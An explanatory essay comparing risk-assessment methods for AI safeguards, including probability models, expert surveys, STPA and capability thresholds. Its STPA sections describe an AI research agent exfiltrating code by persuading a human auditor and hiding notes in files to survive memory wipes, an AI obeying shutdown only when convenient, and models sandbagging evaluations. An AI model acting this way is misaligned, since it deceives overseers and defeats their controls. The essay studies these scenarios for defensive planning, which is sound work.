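Suppose the company believes that the true rate lies between one attempt in ten years and ten attempts a year, and spreads its belief evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale. (This range is invented, like the rest of the worksheet.) The monitoring model ranks first whenever the rate is above 0.4 a year, which happens in about 70% of cases. The highest rates raise the average to about 2.15 attempts a year, so the total expected risk is about 56 points instead of 33.

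Nuclear engineers have worked with explicit probabilities for half a century, using a method called probabilistic risk assessment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes that study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. An event tree starts from a first failure and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works.

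Several research groups now want AI companies to do something similar. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, from the research organisation SaferAI, argues that risk modelling needs both scenarios and estimates, because scenarios alone cannot support decisions about trade-offs and estimates alone leave gaps. AI companies mostly measure what their models can do, but harm also depends on who uses a model and against whom, so a high score on a hacking test is only one input to a risk calculation. A company that doesn't calculate the risk cannot tell how much a safeguard reduces it.

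SaferAI proposes basing some decisions on probabilities, but not all. Its survey of the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries found that all five also set fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable.

### From a scenario to a probability

The modeller begins by splitting a scenario into steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) does this for six risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. For weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. A flowchart shows the steps between them so that a company can look for a safeguard at each one. Chin's aim is to map the pathways, and he assigns no probabilities. He recommends traditional risk methods only for harms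 that follow a fairly straight chain of causes, and methods such as STPA where feedback loops matter.

Francesca Gomez supplies the probabilities in *Threat Analysis to Identify Priorities*. Gomez, who worked in risk management before founding the AI safety organisation Wiser Human, considers an AI system that assesses planned software releases and writes a recommendation and summary for a human decision-maker, whose decision it might manipulate. She estimates the likelihood of each step in this threat from a capability test, an experiment or an expert's assessment, and admits there is "not an exact science to this". She then combines the likelihoods and compares the result with a tolerance of less than 1%.

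With invented numbers, the calculation could look like this. Each probability assumes that the previous steps have happened.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| System tries to influence the decision | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Summary is persuasive enough to mislead | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Human follows it without checking | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The middle values give 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04, which is four times the tolerance. Gomez would first look for an existing safeguard, such as training the readers to recognise persuasion. In her example, no existing safeguard reduces the risk enough, so she works backwards, as in LOPA, to calculate how effective a new control must be. It must catch more than three quarters of the manipulated summaries.

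That answer depends on where the true values fall within their ranges. If all three low values are right, the risk is 0.006 and the company needs no new control. If all three high values are right, the risk is 0.168 and the control must catch 94% of manipulated summaries. Neither extreme is very likely, and a simulation can estimate the probability of each. Three values for each of three steps make 27 combinations. If all 27 are equally likely, a control that catches 80% of manipulated summaries meets the tolerance in 18 of them, and one that catches 90% meets it in 24. The company can then weigh that improvement against the better control's price.

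A Monte Carlo simulation does this with thousands of random draws from continuous ranges, and is needed when a scenario has ten steps instead of three. To rank safeguards, the modeller reruns the simulation with one safeguard changed and records how far the risk falls.

Gomez would also measure false alarms, because they add to reviewers' work. Suppose 2 in 1,000 summaries are manipulated, and the control catches 90% of these but also diverts 5% of the harmless ones. For every 1,000 summaries, reviewers then receive about 50 harmless ones and one or two manipulated ones.

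Her method covers one threat at a time, whereas *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for assessing a whole system. The paper explains why the nuclear method can't be copied directly: an engineer can estimate the reliability of a power grid by combining the known failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers, but a neural network doesn't divide into parts like these. Assessors start instead from aspects of the system, which are its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (the tools and access it has) and the areas of society it could affect. For each aspect, they ask what harm could follow if the system is good at something, and if it is bad at it. They trace pathways forwards from the system and backwards from the harm.

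Assessors place each risk in a band for likelihood and a band for severity, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card. Wisakanto and colleagues use wide bands, such as orders of magnitude, because they don't think the evidence on new or rare harms supports exact probabilities.

That is a reasonable choice, but it makes safeguards hard to rank. If each band covers a factor of ten, a measure that halves a risk will move it to a lower band only about 30% of the time. The coding-agent company's monitoring model might therefore leave the report card unchanged. Bands this wide can show which risks need attention, but they are coarse, which is the problem probability models were supposed to solve. Jackson and colleagues call the framework "robust and defensible", but their judgement is not independent, because Wisakanto is one of them.

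### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cybercrime offers more data than most AI risks, and modellers have gone furthest there. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model has the same basic form:

expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

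The chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities of several steps the attacker has to complete, such as getting into the network and running malicious code. The experts estimate each step's probability on the assumption that the previous step succeeded. The simulation draws all its values from one expert at a time, so that a pessimist's estimates aren't mixed with those of other experts.

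Murray and colleagues calculated the loss attackers would cause without useful AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with AI that can do every task in two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 competition puzzles, and the best model they used could solve 55% of them. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities, and the best system completed 12.5% of the tasks. Because the experts tied their estimates to specific benchmark tasks, a company can look up the modelled risk for a newer AI system without asking them again.

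The estimates took a lot of effort to obtain. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each specialist made 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware against small firms, and the group then discussed and revised their answers. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

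With the AI of October 2025, the expected loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. With AI that could complete both benchmarks, the modelled losses were significantly higher still. Murray and colleagues also calculated how much each factor contributed to the change. In an invented example, AI doubles the number of attackers, raises their chance of success by half and the damage by a fifth, and doesn't change the number of attempts per attacker, so the loss becomes 3.6 times as large. On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition, the extra attackers account for 54% of the increase, better success for 32% and greater damage for 14%. No factor dominated across the nine real models, and attempts per attacker was never the largest.

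These shares show where AI helps attackers, which is not necessarily where a defender should spend money. In the models, an attack must succeed at every step, so halving the chance of success at any step halves the loss, even at a step where AI gives no help. Such a step may be the cheapest place to stop an attack.

The models also can't yet be used to rank an AI company's own safeguards, because Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers have full use of the AI's abilities. They left out a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards because people could still jailbreak even the most advanced AI systems. Adding the factor would be easy. If safeguards stopped half of the attackers from using the AI's abilities, for example, the extra loss due to AI would fall by roughly half. But to rank its safeguards, a company would need to estimate the factor for each one, which is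 hard. The models also leave out any new defences that the victims might adopt.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but they think the results could help with relative questions, such as which risks to prioritise. The results may not be reliable enough for that either. In the models of two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI reduced the expected loss. The language model's output attributed this to current AI tools hindering skilled attackers, which is possible. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the original estimates, which lowered the average, so some of the apparent reduction comes from the width and shape of those ranges.

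Both the humans and the language model estimated the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared directly. Their probabilities differed by 6% on average. The language model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and multiplication makes such gaps much larger. If three factors are each 70% too low, their product is 97% too low. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's.

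There is still no accepted way to build these models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells companies to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and report no consensus on what that is. Murray helped write both papers, so this assessment comes from people who want the method to succeed.

### What experts think of the risks

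If nobody has modelled a harm, a company can at least ask experts how likely it is. The largest recent attempt is by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study associated with MIT's catalogue of AI risks. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and used the Delphi technique, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Participants rated only risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

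For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy or privacy on a comparable scale. If companies and governments add no new AI safeguards, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. They also estimated the chances if everyone makes "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks:

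| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe releases | 16.6% | 7% |

Competition has the lowest starting risk of these five, but it falls by ten percentage points, about as much as any of them. Saeri and colleagues caution that the survey can't show whether measures against it offer good value, because they deliberately left the "pragmatic efforts" vague and different experts may have imagined different policies. Larger risks can also fall further.

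The 18 probabilities also cannot simply be combined, because Saeri and colleagues expect the catastrophes to be correlated. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The experts did not estimate this overall chance, and a probability model would need to include the correlations.

The percentages are probably better read as degrees of concern than as forecasts. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of belief. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, but those tournaments used stricter definitions,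 one of which required 800 million deaths.

The survey never asked which mitigations work, which is a more serious gap for choosing safeguards. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study on that question. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2025) collected 831 proposed mitigations from 13 documents and sorted them by type, but didn't estimate their effects. One of those documents, a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, asked experts whether they agreed with each of 50 safety practices, but a company can't put agreement into a risk calculation. Even then, 26% of respondents answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, the practice of managing risks across a whole company.

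### Which safeguard to maintain

A model with usable numbers can also show which existing safeguard would increase risk the most if a company lost it. Nuclear engineers measure this with risk achievement worth, which is the total risk with one safeguard removed, divided by the present total. A value of 1 means that losing the safeguard would not change the total risk.

For the coding agent, removing a safeguard means setting its probability of failure on demand (PFD) to 1. The present total is 33 points.

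| Safeguard | Risk in its scenario now | Risk without it | Total without it | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access rights | 10 | 100 | 123 | 3.7 |
| Training to refuse harmful requests | 3 | 300 | 330 | 10 |
| Automated tests for sabotage | 20 | 40 | 53 | 1.6 |

The safeguard against harmful assistance is the most important to maintain, even though harmful assistance has the smallest residual risk. That risk is small only because the agent refuses 99 harmful requests in 100. A manager who looked only at the residual risks might spend less on checking that a new version of the agent still refuses, and could end up with ten times the total risk. Sabotage is the largest residual risk and a good target for new measures, but losing the current automated tests would only double that risk, because they already miss half of the attempts.

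The measure can understate the importance of safeguards that overlap. Suppose the company adds the refusal classifier, which stops 80% of the harmful assistance that gets past the agent's training. The total falls to 30.6 points. If the training then failed and the classifier still stopped 80%, the total would be 90, so the training's risk achievement worth drops from 10 to 2.9. An engineer who checks the two safeguards one at a time could decide that neither matters much and neglect both.

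Removing a safeguard may also change how people behave. The calculation keeps harmful requests at 100 a year, but users would probably send more if they discovered that the agent had stopped refusing.

### Estimating without failure records

The main objection to ranking safeguards by modelled probabilities is that nobody has the data to estimate them. A depot engineer can look up how often gauges stick, but there is no comparable record of AI agents sabotaging their employers or helping to cause mass deaths. A simulation might therefore turn guesses into results that look far more reliable than they are. Even cybercrime is poorly recorded. Murray and colleagues found that attackers publish little, victims often hide attacks, and sources give widely different values for the same statistic.

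Modellers reply that a worksheet depends on guesses too. When a team gives a failure 5 out of 10 for occurrence, it has also estimated a frequency, but nobody outside the team can tell what it was. Building a model requires the team to state the estimate with a range, list the assumptions behind it and test whether a different value would change the decision. This convinces me that teams should write their numbers down, but not that the numbers are good enough to rank safeguards.

 

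Ranges help only if they are wide enough. In the ransomware study, only some of the experts who disagreed sharply with their colleagues gave suitably wide ranges. The espionage result shows that too narrow a range can also shift the average. Extreme losses are especially hard to judge, and Murray and colleagues suggest modelling them separately instead of relying on experts to allow for them.

Assumptions are more useful when they are written down. The ransomware experts estimated each factor separately, so Murray and colleagues could see that the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success at each step. Researchers now know which estimates to improve first. Written assumptions can still be false, however, and Wisakanto and colleagues warn that a false assumption about a system's behaviour or its safeguards can invalidate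 a whole assessment.

Sensitivity tests are the best part of the reply, because a ranking can be right even when the estimates behind it are wrong. If every estimate were ten times too high, the order of the safeguards would stay the same. The order can change when some estimates are further off than others, and a sensitivity test can show how large the errors would have to be. For the coding agent, refusal training has the highest risk achievement worth at any sabotage rate below about 15 attempts a year, which is 15 times the company's guess, so the company can rely on that result without knowing the rate precisely. Its decision to buy the monitoring model first is more fragile, because the order changes if the rate is below 0.4 attempts a year.

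Testing the agent could narrow the range, but showing that an event is rare takes many tests. If an event never happens in n independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Suppose the agent does 100,000 jobs a year and the company sees no sabotage in 1,000 test jobs. The true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 300 attempts a year. About 20,000 tests without sabotage would be enough to confirm that refusal training is the most important safeguard to maintain. The company would need about 750,000 to show that the rate is below 0.4 attempts a year and that the monitoring model should not come first. Both figures assume that testers would recognise sabotage and that the agent behaves the same way in tests as at work.

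A sensitivity test also covers only what is in the model. Varying the number of attackers in the cyber models cannot show the effect of safeguards that were left out, or of kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. Murray and colleagues say that unknown attacks would need a different method.

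## The case for analysing control and feedback instead of failures

In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, although none of its safety devices had failed. Operators were restarting the reactor after a short stop to replace its catalyst pellets. They warmed it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once confirmed this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. The two reacted and produced gas, which raised the pressure. The liquid level in a connected vessel also rose too high, so an automatic system closed the line to the flare, the plant's exhaust gas system, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure soon rose too fast for the relief devices.

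LOPA has no good way to record what that automatic system did at Moerdijk, because a probability of failure on demand (PFD) measures only how likely a safeguard is to fail to act. The system did act, and it helped to cause the explosion by trapping the gas, which a more reliable version would have been even more likely to do.

Nancy Leveson of MIT, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), uses the Moerdijk accident to argue that the process industry has too narrow an idea of what causes accidents. HAZOP, fault trees, bow-ties and standard probabilistic risk assessment date from a time when most accidents began with a broken part or a mistake. Engineers who use them try to make each part more reliable, or put barriers between one failure and the next. Leveson thinks this misses a growing share of accidents. Software doesn't wear out, but it causes harm when it does exactly what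 its developers intended and that is unsafe in the plant around it. She rates HAZOP above fault trees and bow-ties because it covers unusual operating conditions as well as failures. She still counts broken parts as one cause among several.

*A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017) gives an example from aviation. Software on the Airbus A320 stopped pilots from using the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft on the ground, until each main landing gear carried 6.3 tons and a wheel was turning at 72 knots or more. In one unusual landing, the reversers did not deploy until nine seconds after touchdown. The pilots could not override the software, and the plane ran off the runway and caught fire.

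Leveson treats human error the same way. The Moerdijk operators turned up the heat when the reactor was already too hot because they thought it was warming too slowly. A worksheet would record this as a mistake with some probability, but nobody had trained them to start up the plant, their instructions were incomplete, and their screens did not show how fast the temperature was rising. More careful operators with the same information might well have done the same, so the useful measures are a better display and an automatic stop.

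Any method can miss a danger that everyone believes is impossible, and Shell's hazard analysts shared the false belief about the catalyst. Leveson recommends that analysts write down the assumptions that safety depends on and have someone watch for changes, such as a new catalyst composition. This fails if analysts leave out an assumption because everyone takes it for granted.

Leveson's best evidence for system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which she helped to develop, is a 2022 comparison by Jamal and colleagues at a fertiliser plant. An experienced HAZOP team had analysed part of the plant before it opened and produced 436 actions. The team missed that a gas valve needed to close when another unit shut down, and this gap later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team, which didn't know about the fire, then used STPA and found both the cause and the remedy with less than half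 the people and less than half the time. The result is impressive, but HAZOP had already missed something at this plant, so the comparison cannot show how often STPA would miss a cause that HAZOP finds. Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist.

### The four steps of STPA

In STPA, a controller is any person, team or program that gives instructions to something else. It receives feedback about what it controls and decides what to do using a process model, which is its picture of the current situation. The operators at Moerdijk had a wrong process model because their feedback was poor. Leveson therefore defines risk by how well controls keep a system within safe limits, instead of by the probability and severity of failures.

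The invented example below applies the four steps to a company whose release board reads evaluation results and decides whether customers may use a new AI model.

The analysts first list the losses the company wants to avoid, such as serious harm to people outside it, and then the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss if conditions are bad enough, not a source of harm such as petrol. The hazard here is that customers have access to a model with a dangerous ability that its safeguards do not cover. The analysts then restate the hazard as a constraint that no such model may be in use.

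For the second step, the analysts draw the control structure. It is usually a diagram, but a table can hold the same information:

| Controller | Instructions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Give the board a release date | Board's progress reports |
| Release board | Approves, refuses or withdraws a model | Evaluators' test report |
| Operations staff | Put the model online or switch it off | Usage logs and customer complaints |

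The table shows that the board can withdraw a model, but the logs and complaints that might give it a reason to do so go only to the operations staff. Engineers at Google often find such gaps in feedback. Google reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that most software developers design the path for instructions carefully but spend less time, if any, on the path for feedback.

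The third step takes each instruction and looks for four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the board's approval, they might be these:

| How the instruction is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | Board holds back a new version that would fix a dangerous flaw in the current one |
| Wrongly given | Board approves a model that can break into company networks |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Board approves the model before the last tests finish |
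| Lasts for the wrong time | Approval stays in force after developers give the model new tools |

A team that thought only about careless approvals would probably miss the first row, in which the board causes harm by being cautious.

Finally, the analysts work out why each unsafe instruction might happen, and they write a requirement to prevent it. These are three reasons why a conscientious board might approve the model that can break into networks:

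| Scenario | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Developers trained the model further after the tests | Report names the version tested, and further training cancels it |
| Report states that the model did not complete a hacking task, and the board concludes that it cannot | Report states how much time and help the model had |
| Board doubts the results but believes only executives can move the date | Board may refuse without the executives' consent |

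In the first scenario, the evaluators test the model they received, the developers improve it and the board reads the report. Everybody does their job, so a list of each team's possible failures could easily omit this scenario.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) identifies a similar scenario for a much more modest product, a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. One unsafe action in the analysis is upgrading to a new language model without thorough checks. The developers trust the new version because it is better in general, and do not look at how it works with the service that supplies the trail information.

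### Applying STPA to AI

The most detailed application of STPA to frontier AI is Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops and discussions with experts, but Mylius found that they describe no systematic method for identifying hazards. He analysed a sketch, published by Korbak and colleagues, of a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The sketch concerns an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company and might try to send secret code outside. A weaker model monitors the agent, a human auditor inspects suspicious work, and software wipes the agent's memory between tasks.

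Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards, then followed one hazard, the agent sending sensitive data outside, through all four steps. He worked out scenarios for four unsafe actions, chosen for variety and not because they were the most important:

| Unsafe action | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Safety team is slow to shut the agent down | Managers want the research finished, and security staff lack the authority to overrule them |
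| Memory wipe does not work | The wipe has a bug, and nothing checks that the memory is gone |
| Auditor passes malicious work | The agent has persuaded the auditor, whose decisions nobody else checks |
| Agent keeps notes between tasks | It hides them in small changes to files it is allowed to edit |

Mylius describes several of the causes he found as novel. Some are technical and others are human, organisational or operational, and he thinks covering them would strengthen the safety case. The auditor scenario shows why he prefers STPA to methods that analyse one component at a time, since it can occur only if the agent has a channel to the auditor and the auditor is open to persuasion.

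The comparison is still an easy test to pass, because Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be exhaustive, and a careful second look by any method would probably have added something. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. He also worked from a published description instead of a real deployment, and he recommends a trial with information from a system's developers.

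Researchers have tried STPA on real AI projects, though on less powerful systems. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) analysed a model that warns Dutch doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They consulted people who work on such systems, and for the insulin case they met two researchers monthly for eight months. They then wrote a guideline based on this work, called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

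The four steps carried over to all three cases, but Rismani and colleagues had to adapt them. They added losses such as those of privacy and creativity to the usual deaths and damage. They also found that an AI system's place in the control structure can change. The sepsis model only advises doctors, but if a hospital required them to act on its alarms, the model would in effect control them. The analysis also had to account for time, because developers may retrain a model, or users may find new purposes for it, faster than anyone updates the safeguards. The hazards in the sepsis case include inadequate evaluation of the model, but even a sound evaluation of the model alone could miss a misdiagnosis caused by a doctor trusting an imperfect alarm too much.

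Rismani and colleagues taught PHASE to graduate students on an ethics course, presented it at workshops, and revised it in response to feedback. This testing can show whether people understand the guideline, but not whether it helps them find more hazards or the right ones. One person did most of the work on the three analyses, and Rismani and colleagues warn that an analyst's values affect the result. They suggest that several analysts work separately and compare their lists.

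A shared list of prompts could reduce that dependence on the analyst. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) wrote one for AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, to serve the same purpose as the guide words in a HAZOP. They took a simple loop, in which people control a process that contains an AI system, and asked how the AI could make each part of the loop go wrong. In one entry, which concerns the off switch, the people in charge assume that the AI shares their goals, but it has different ones and obeys only when obeying does not interfere with them. Another entry is that an AI system may act much faster than its human controllers can respond.

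Barrett and colleagues tried the list on an example in which an intelligence agency uses AI agents to monitor chats. They left out systems with several interacting AI agents, AI that improves itself, AI controllers and malicious insiders, which include many of the cases that worry AI safety researchers most. They did not compare their list with other methods and do not claim it is complete. They also leave open whether it could apply to AI far more capable than people, which may be impossible to control. If it is, they suggest that trying to draw the control structure could at least show designers that they should not build the system.

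Controls on AI also exist outside the company that runs it. *Engineering a Safer World* (2026), an essay that borrows the title of Leveson's book, draws on risk modelling that its author did at the UK's AI Security Institute in 2024. It examines whether people at every level of oversight, from the staff who run a model to company leaders, regulators and the public, can see what is happening, understand it, decide well and act on the decision. False logs would prevent staff from seeing what is happening. A regulator might have full access to a company but too few people to understand what it learns, or might take years to write a standard. If AI takes over research work, fewer people inside the company will be able to notice and report problems. The essay also raises the possibility that AI systems could interfere with these controls. It is a good guide to where an analyst might look, but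 it does not report the results of the Institute's modelling.

### How long an analysis takes

STPA has a reputation for being slow, which is a concern because AI companies replace their models often. In response, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of an online service. They found defects, and Google says that discovering them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a large benefit for a small effort, but it is Google's own judgement in hindsight and concerns outages of ordinary software. Google has kept using the method since. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, present it as the next stage in the company's reliability work, and Google staff helped to teach a workshop on it at MIT in March 2026.

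*STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes an even smaller analysis, of a programme that selects training material about generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week for four months, and the whole analysis took about 50 hours. They considered the result accurate but "not exhaustive". Learning the method takes longer than you might expect from these figures. Google found it very hard to teach people to draw a useful control structure in a two-day workshop, mainly because participants struggled to choose the right level of detail.

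### Choosing among the requirements

A company that completes an STPA has a list of requirements but no probabilities, so it cannot tell from the analysis which requirement to meet first. PHASE also leaves this decision to its readers, recommending on its final page that they turn their findings into safety requirements and prioritise them. It describes developing requirements as beyond its scope.

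The list of possible measures can be very long. For the hiking chatbot, Hong and colleagues identified 20 groups of people with an interest in it, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. They merged the hazards into 50 and found 10 to 15 possible measures for each, or 500 to 750 in total. A language model did much of the work, and covering all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. Mylius hopes that language models will make STPA cheaper, and this result suggests that they can. But it also makes choosing among the measures the difficult part.

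Hong and colleagues chose three hazards to pursue: poor personalisation, no monitoring dashboard, and no way for users to withdraw consent. Their list also included a chatbot that sends people onto trails in dangerous conditions, which most people would consider more serious than poor personalisation. The three hazards were enough to illustrate the method, but its four steps would not stop a real company from making the same choice.

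Mylius replies that a company can start from the losses it most wants to avoid. Analysts record which hazards each unsafe action could cause and which losses each hazard could lead to, so they can pick the worst loss and ignore every action not linked to it. They still need the full control structure, but they avoid most of the work in the fourth step. For the hiking chatbot, they would prioritise injuries to walkers over poor personalisation.

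This reply works well for choosing between losses but much less well for choosing between measures against the same loss. In Mylius's table, each of the four unsafe actions could lead to at least 10 of the 18 hazards, and all four could lead to the agent sending out secret code. Starting from the theft of code therefore does not rank them. A company with money for one measure would not know whether to fix the memory wipe, add a second auditor, watch for hidden notes or give its security staff more authority.

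Mylius also argues that expert judgement may be the best method when data are scarce and the harm could be severe, because calculations can fail for events without precedent. That is a fair defence of leaving out probabilities, but the company still has to choose what to fund first. If it funds the second auditor before the memory check, somebody has judged that persuasion is the more urgent problem. Leveson's definition of risk helps a little more. It gives priority to limits that nobody enforces, as when a release board never hears about complaints, but it does not settle which of two weak controls to strengthen.

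A company could instead use STPA to find the scenarios and then estimate them in a worksheet or a probability model. Some would be easier to estimate than an agent's sabotage, because they concern the company's own routines and leave records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the release board reviews 30 releases and finds that developers trained the model further after the tests in three of them, and that executives overruled a request for more time in one. Naming the tested version in the report would then address the more frequent problem with almost no extra work. The company could not use its records to count successful attempts to persuade an auditor, because each one would look like an ordinary approval.

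## Two alternatives to ranking: fixed capability thresholds and stopping the activity

Frontier AI developers test what a model can do and decide beforehand how to respond if it can do something dangerous, however rarely anyone might try it. This lets them act even when they cannot count events such as successful attempts to persuade an auditor. Other people, several of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think no set of safeguards would make the most advanced models safe enough and that developers should stop building them. Neither approach starts by comparing how much risk each safeguard removes.

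### How a capability threshold works

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes the two-stage system that the Forum's members, which are leading AI developers, typically use. Evaluators first test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help with making a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them and decides whether the residual risk is acceptable for further training or release.

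Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold of this kind for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For these models, Anthropic promises to maintain classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, controls on who may bypass the classifiers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model. Evaluators can test whether a model gives that sort of help without having to guess how many people want such a weapon. Because the company knows the threshold in advance, it can also start building the safeguards before any model crosses it.

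*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares such thresholds with safety integrity levels, the standard grades of reliability for industrial safety equipment. The resemblance is partial because engineers derive a safety integrity level from a risk assessment, much as LOPA showed how reliable the petrol tank's automatic trip had to be. With a capability threshold, the test result determines the safeguards without that assessment.

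Some thresholds are much harder to test. Anthropic's models cross its AI research threshold if they could replace all its researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if AI progress doubles in speed, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before, and automated research is a plausible cause. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, a normal year brings a ninefold gain and a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The company then has to judge how much of the gain came from automation and how much from hiring or buying more computers.

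In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force. But it said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

A company can also cross a clearly defined threshold without noticing, because its tests can miss an ability. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer published by MIRI, points out that evaluations show only the minimum a model can do. Users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities, or the model may underperform on purpose. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, although it thought the risk of a serious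 underestimate was low.

### Choosing safeguards after the threshold

Once a model has crossed a threshold, the company still has to choose among the available safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum sorts them into five types:

| Type | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting what the model knows | Remove dangerous material from the training data | Users can supply the missing knowledge; vaccine researchers may need it |
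| Training how it behaves | Train the model to refuse harmful requests | Nobody knows how reliable this can become |
| Detecting misuse | Screen requests and answers with a classifier | A strict classifier blocks harmless requests |
| Controlling access | Verify users; restrict the model's tools | Checks burden honest users and reduce their privacy |
| Supporting outside defences | Help to improve screening of DNA orders | Other organisations have to act |

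Developers usually combine several types of safeguard. The Forum suggests that a model with better-trained behaviour might need fewer access restrictions, but it does not estimate how far one safeguard can replace another.

If a company refused to release a model until its safeguards met a fixed threshold, the order in which it built them would hardly matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold allows at most 5% of misuse attempts to succeed. A classifier misses 10% of attempts and identity checks miss 20%, so neither is enough alone. If they fail independently, together they let through 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. As long as the company holds the model back until both work, nobody can misuse a half-protected version.

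When people already use a model, the company needs to know which protection to install first. This can apply before release, when staff already rely on the model. Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and that outsiders know little about how companies make those decisions.

A company also has to choose which safeguards to combine. In the same invented example, filtering the training data stops half of the attempts. The filter and the classifier together would let through exactly 5% of attempts, so the company could use the filter instead of identity checks if it cost less. To work this out, the company needs a failure probability for each safeguard, as in LOPA.

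According to the Forum, some developers and outside researchers have begun building models that compare the risk with and without safeguards. These models combine tests of how hard the safeguards are to defeat with experts' estimates of how many attackers there are and how hard they will try. Evaluators did not have to guess at these things in the first stage because they used a threshold.

### Arguing that the safeguards are enough

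Anthropic's original policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability, and the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic dropped that promise when it completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

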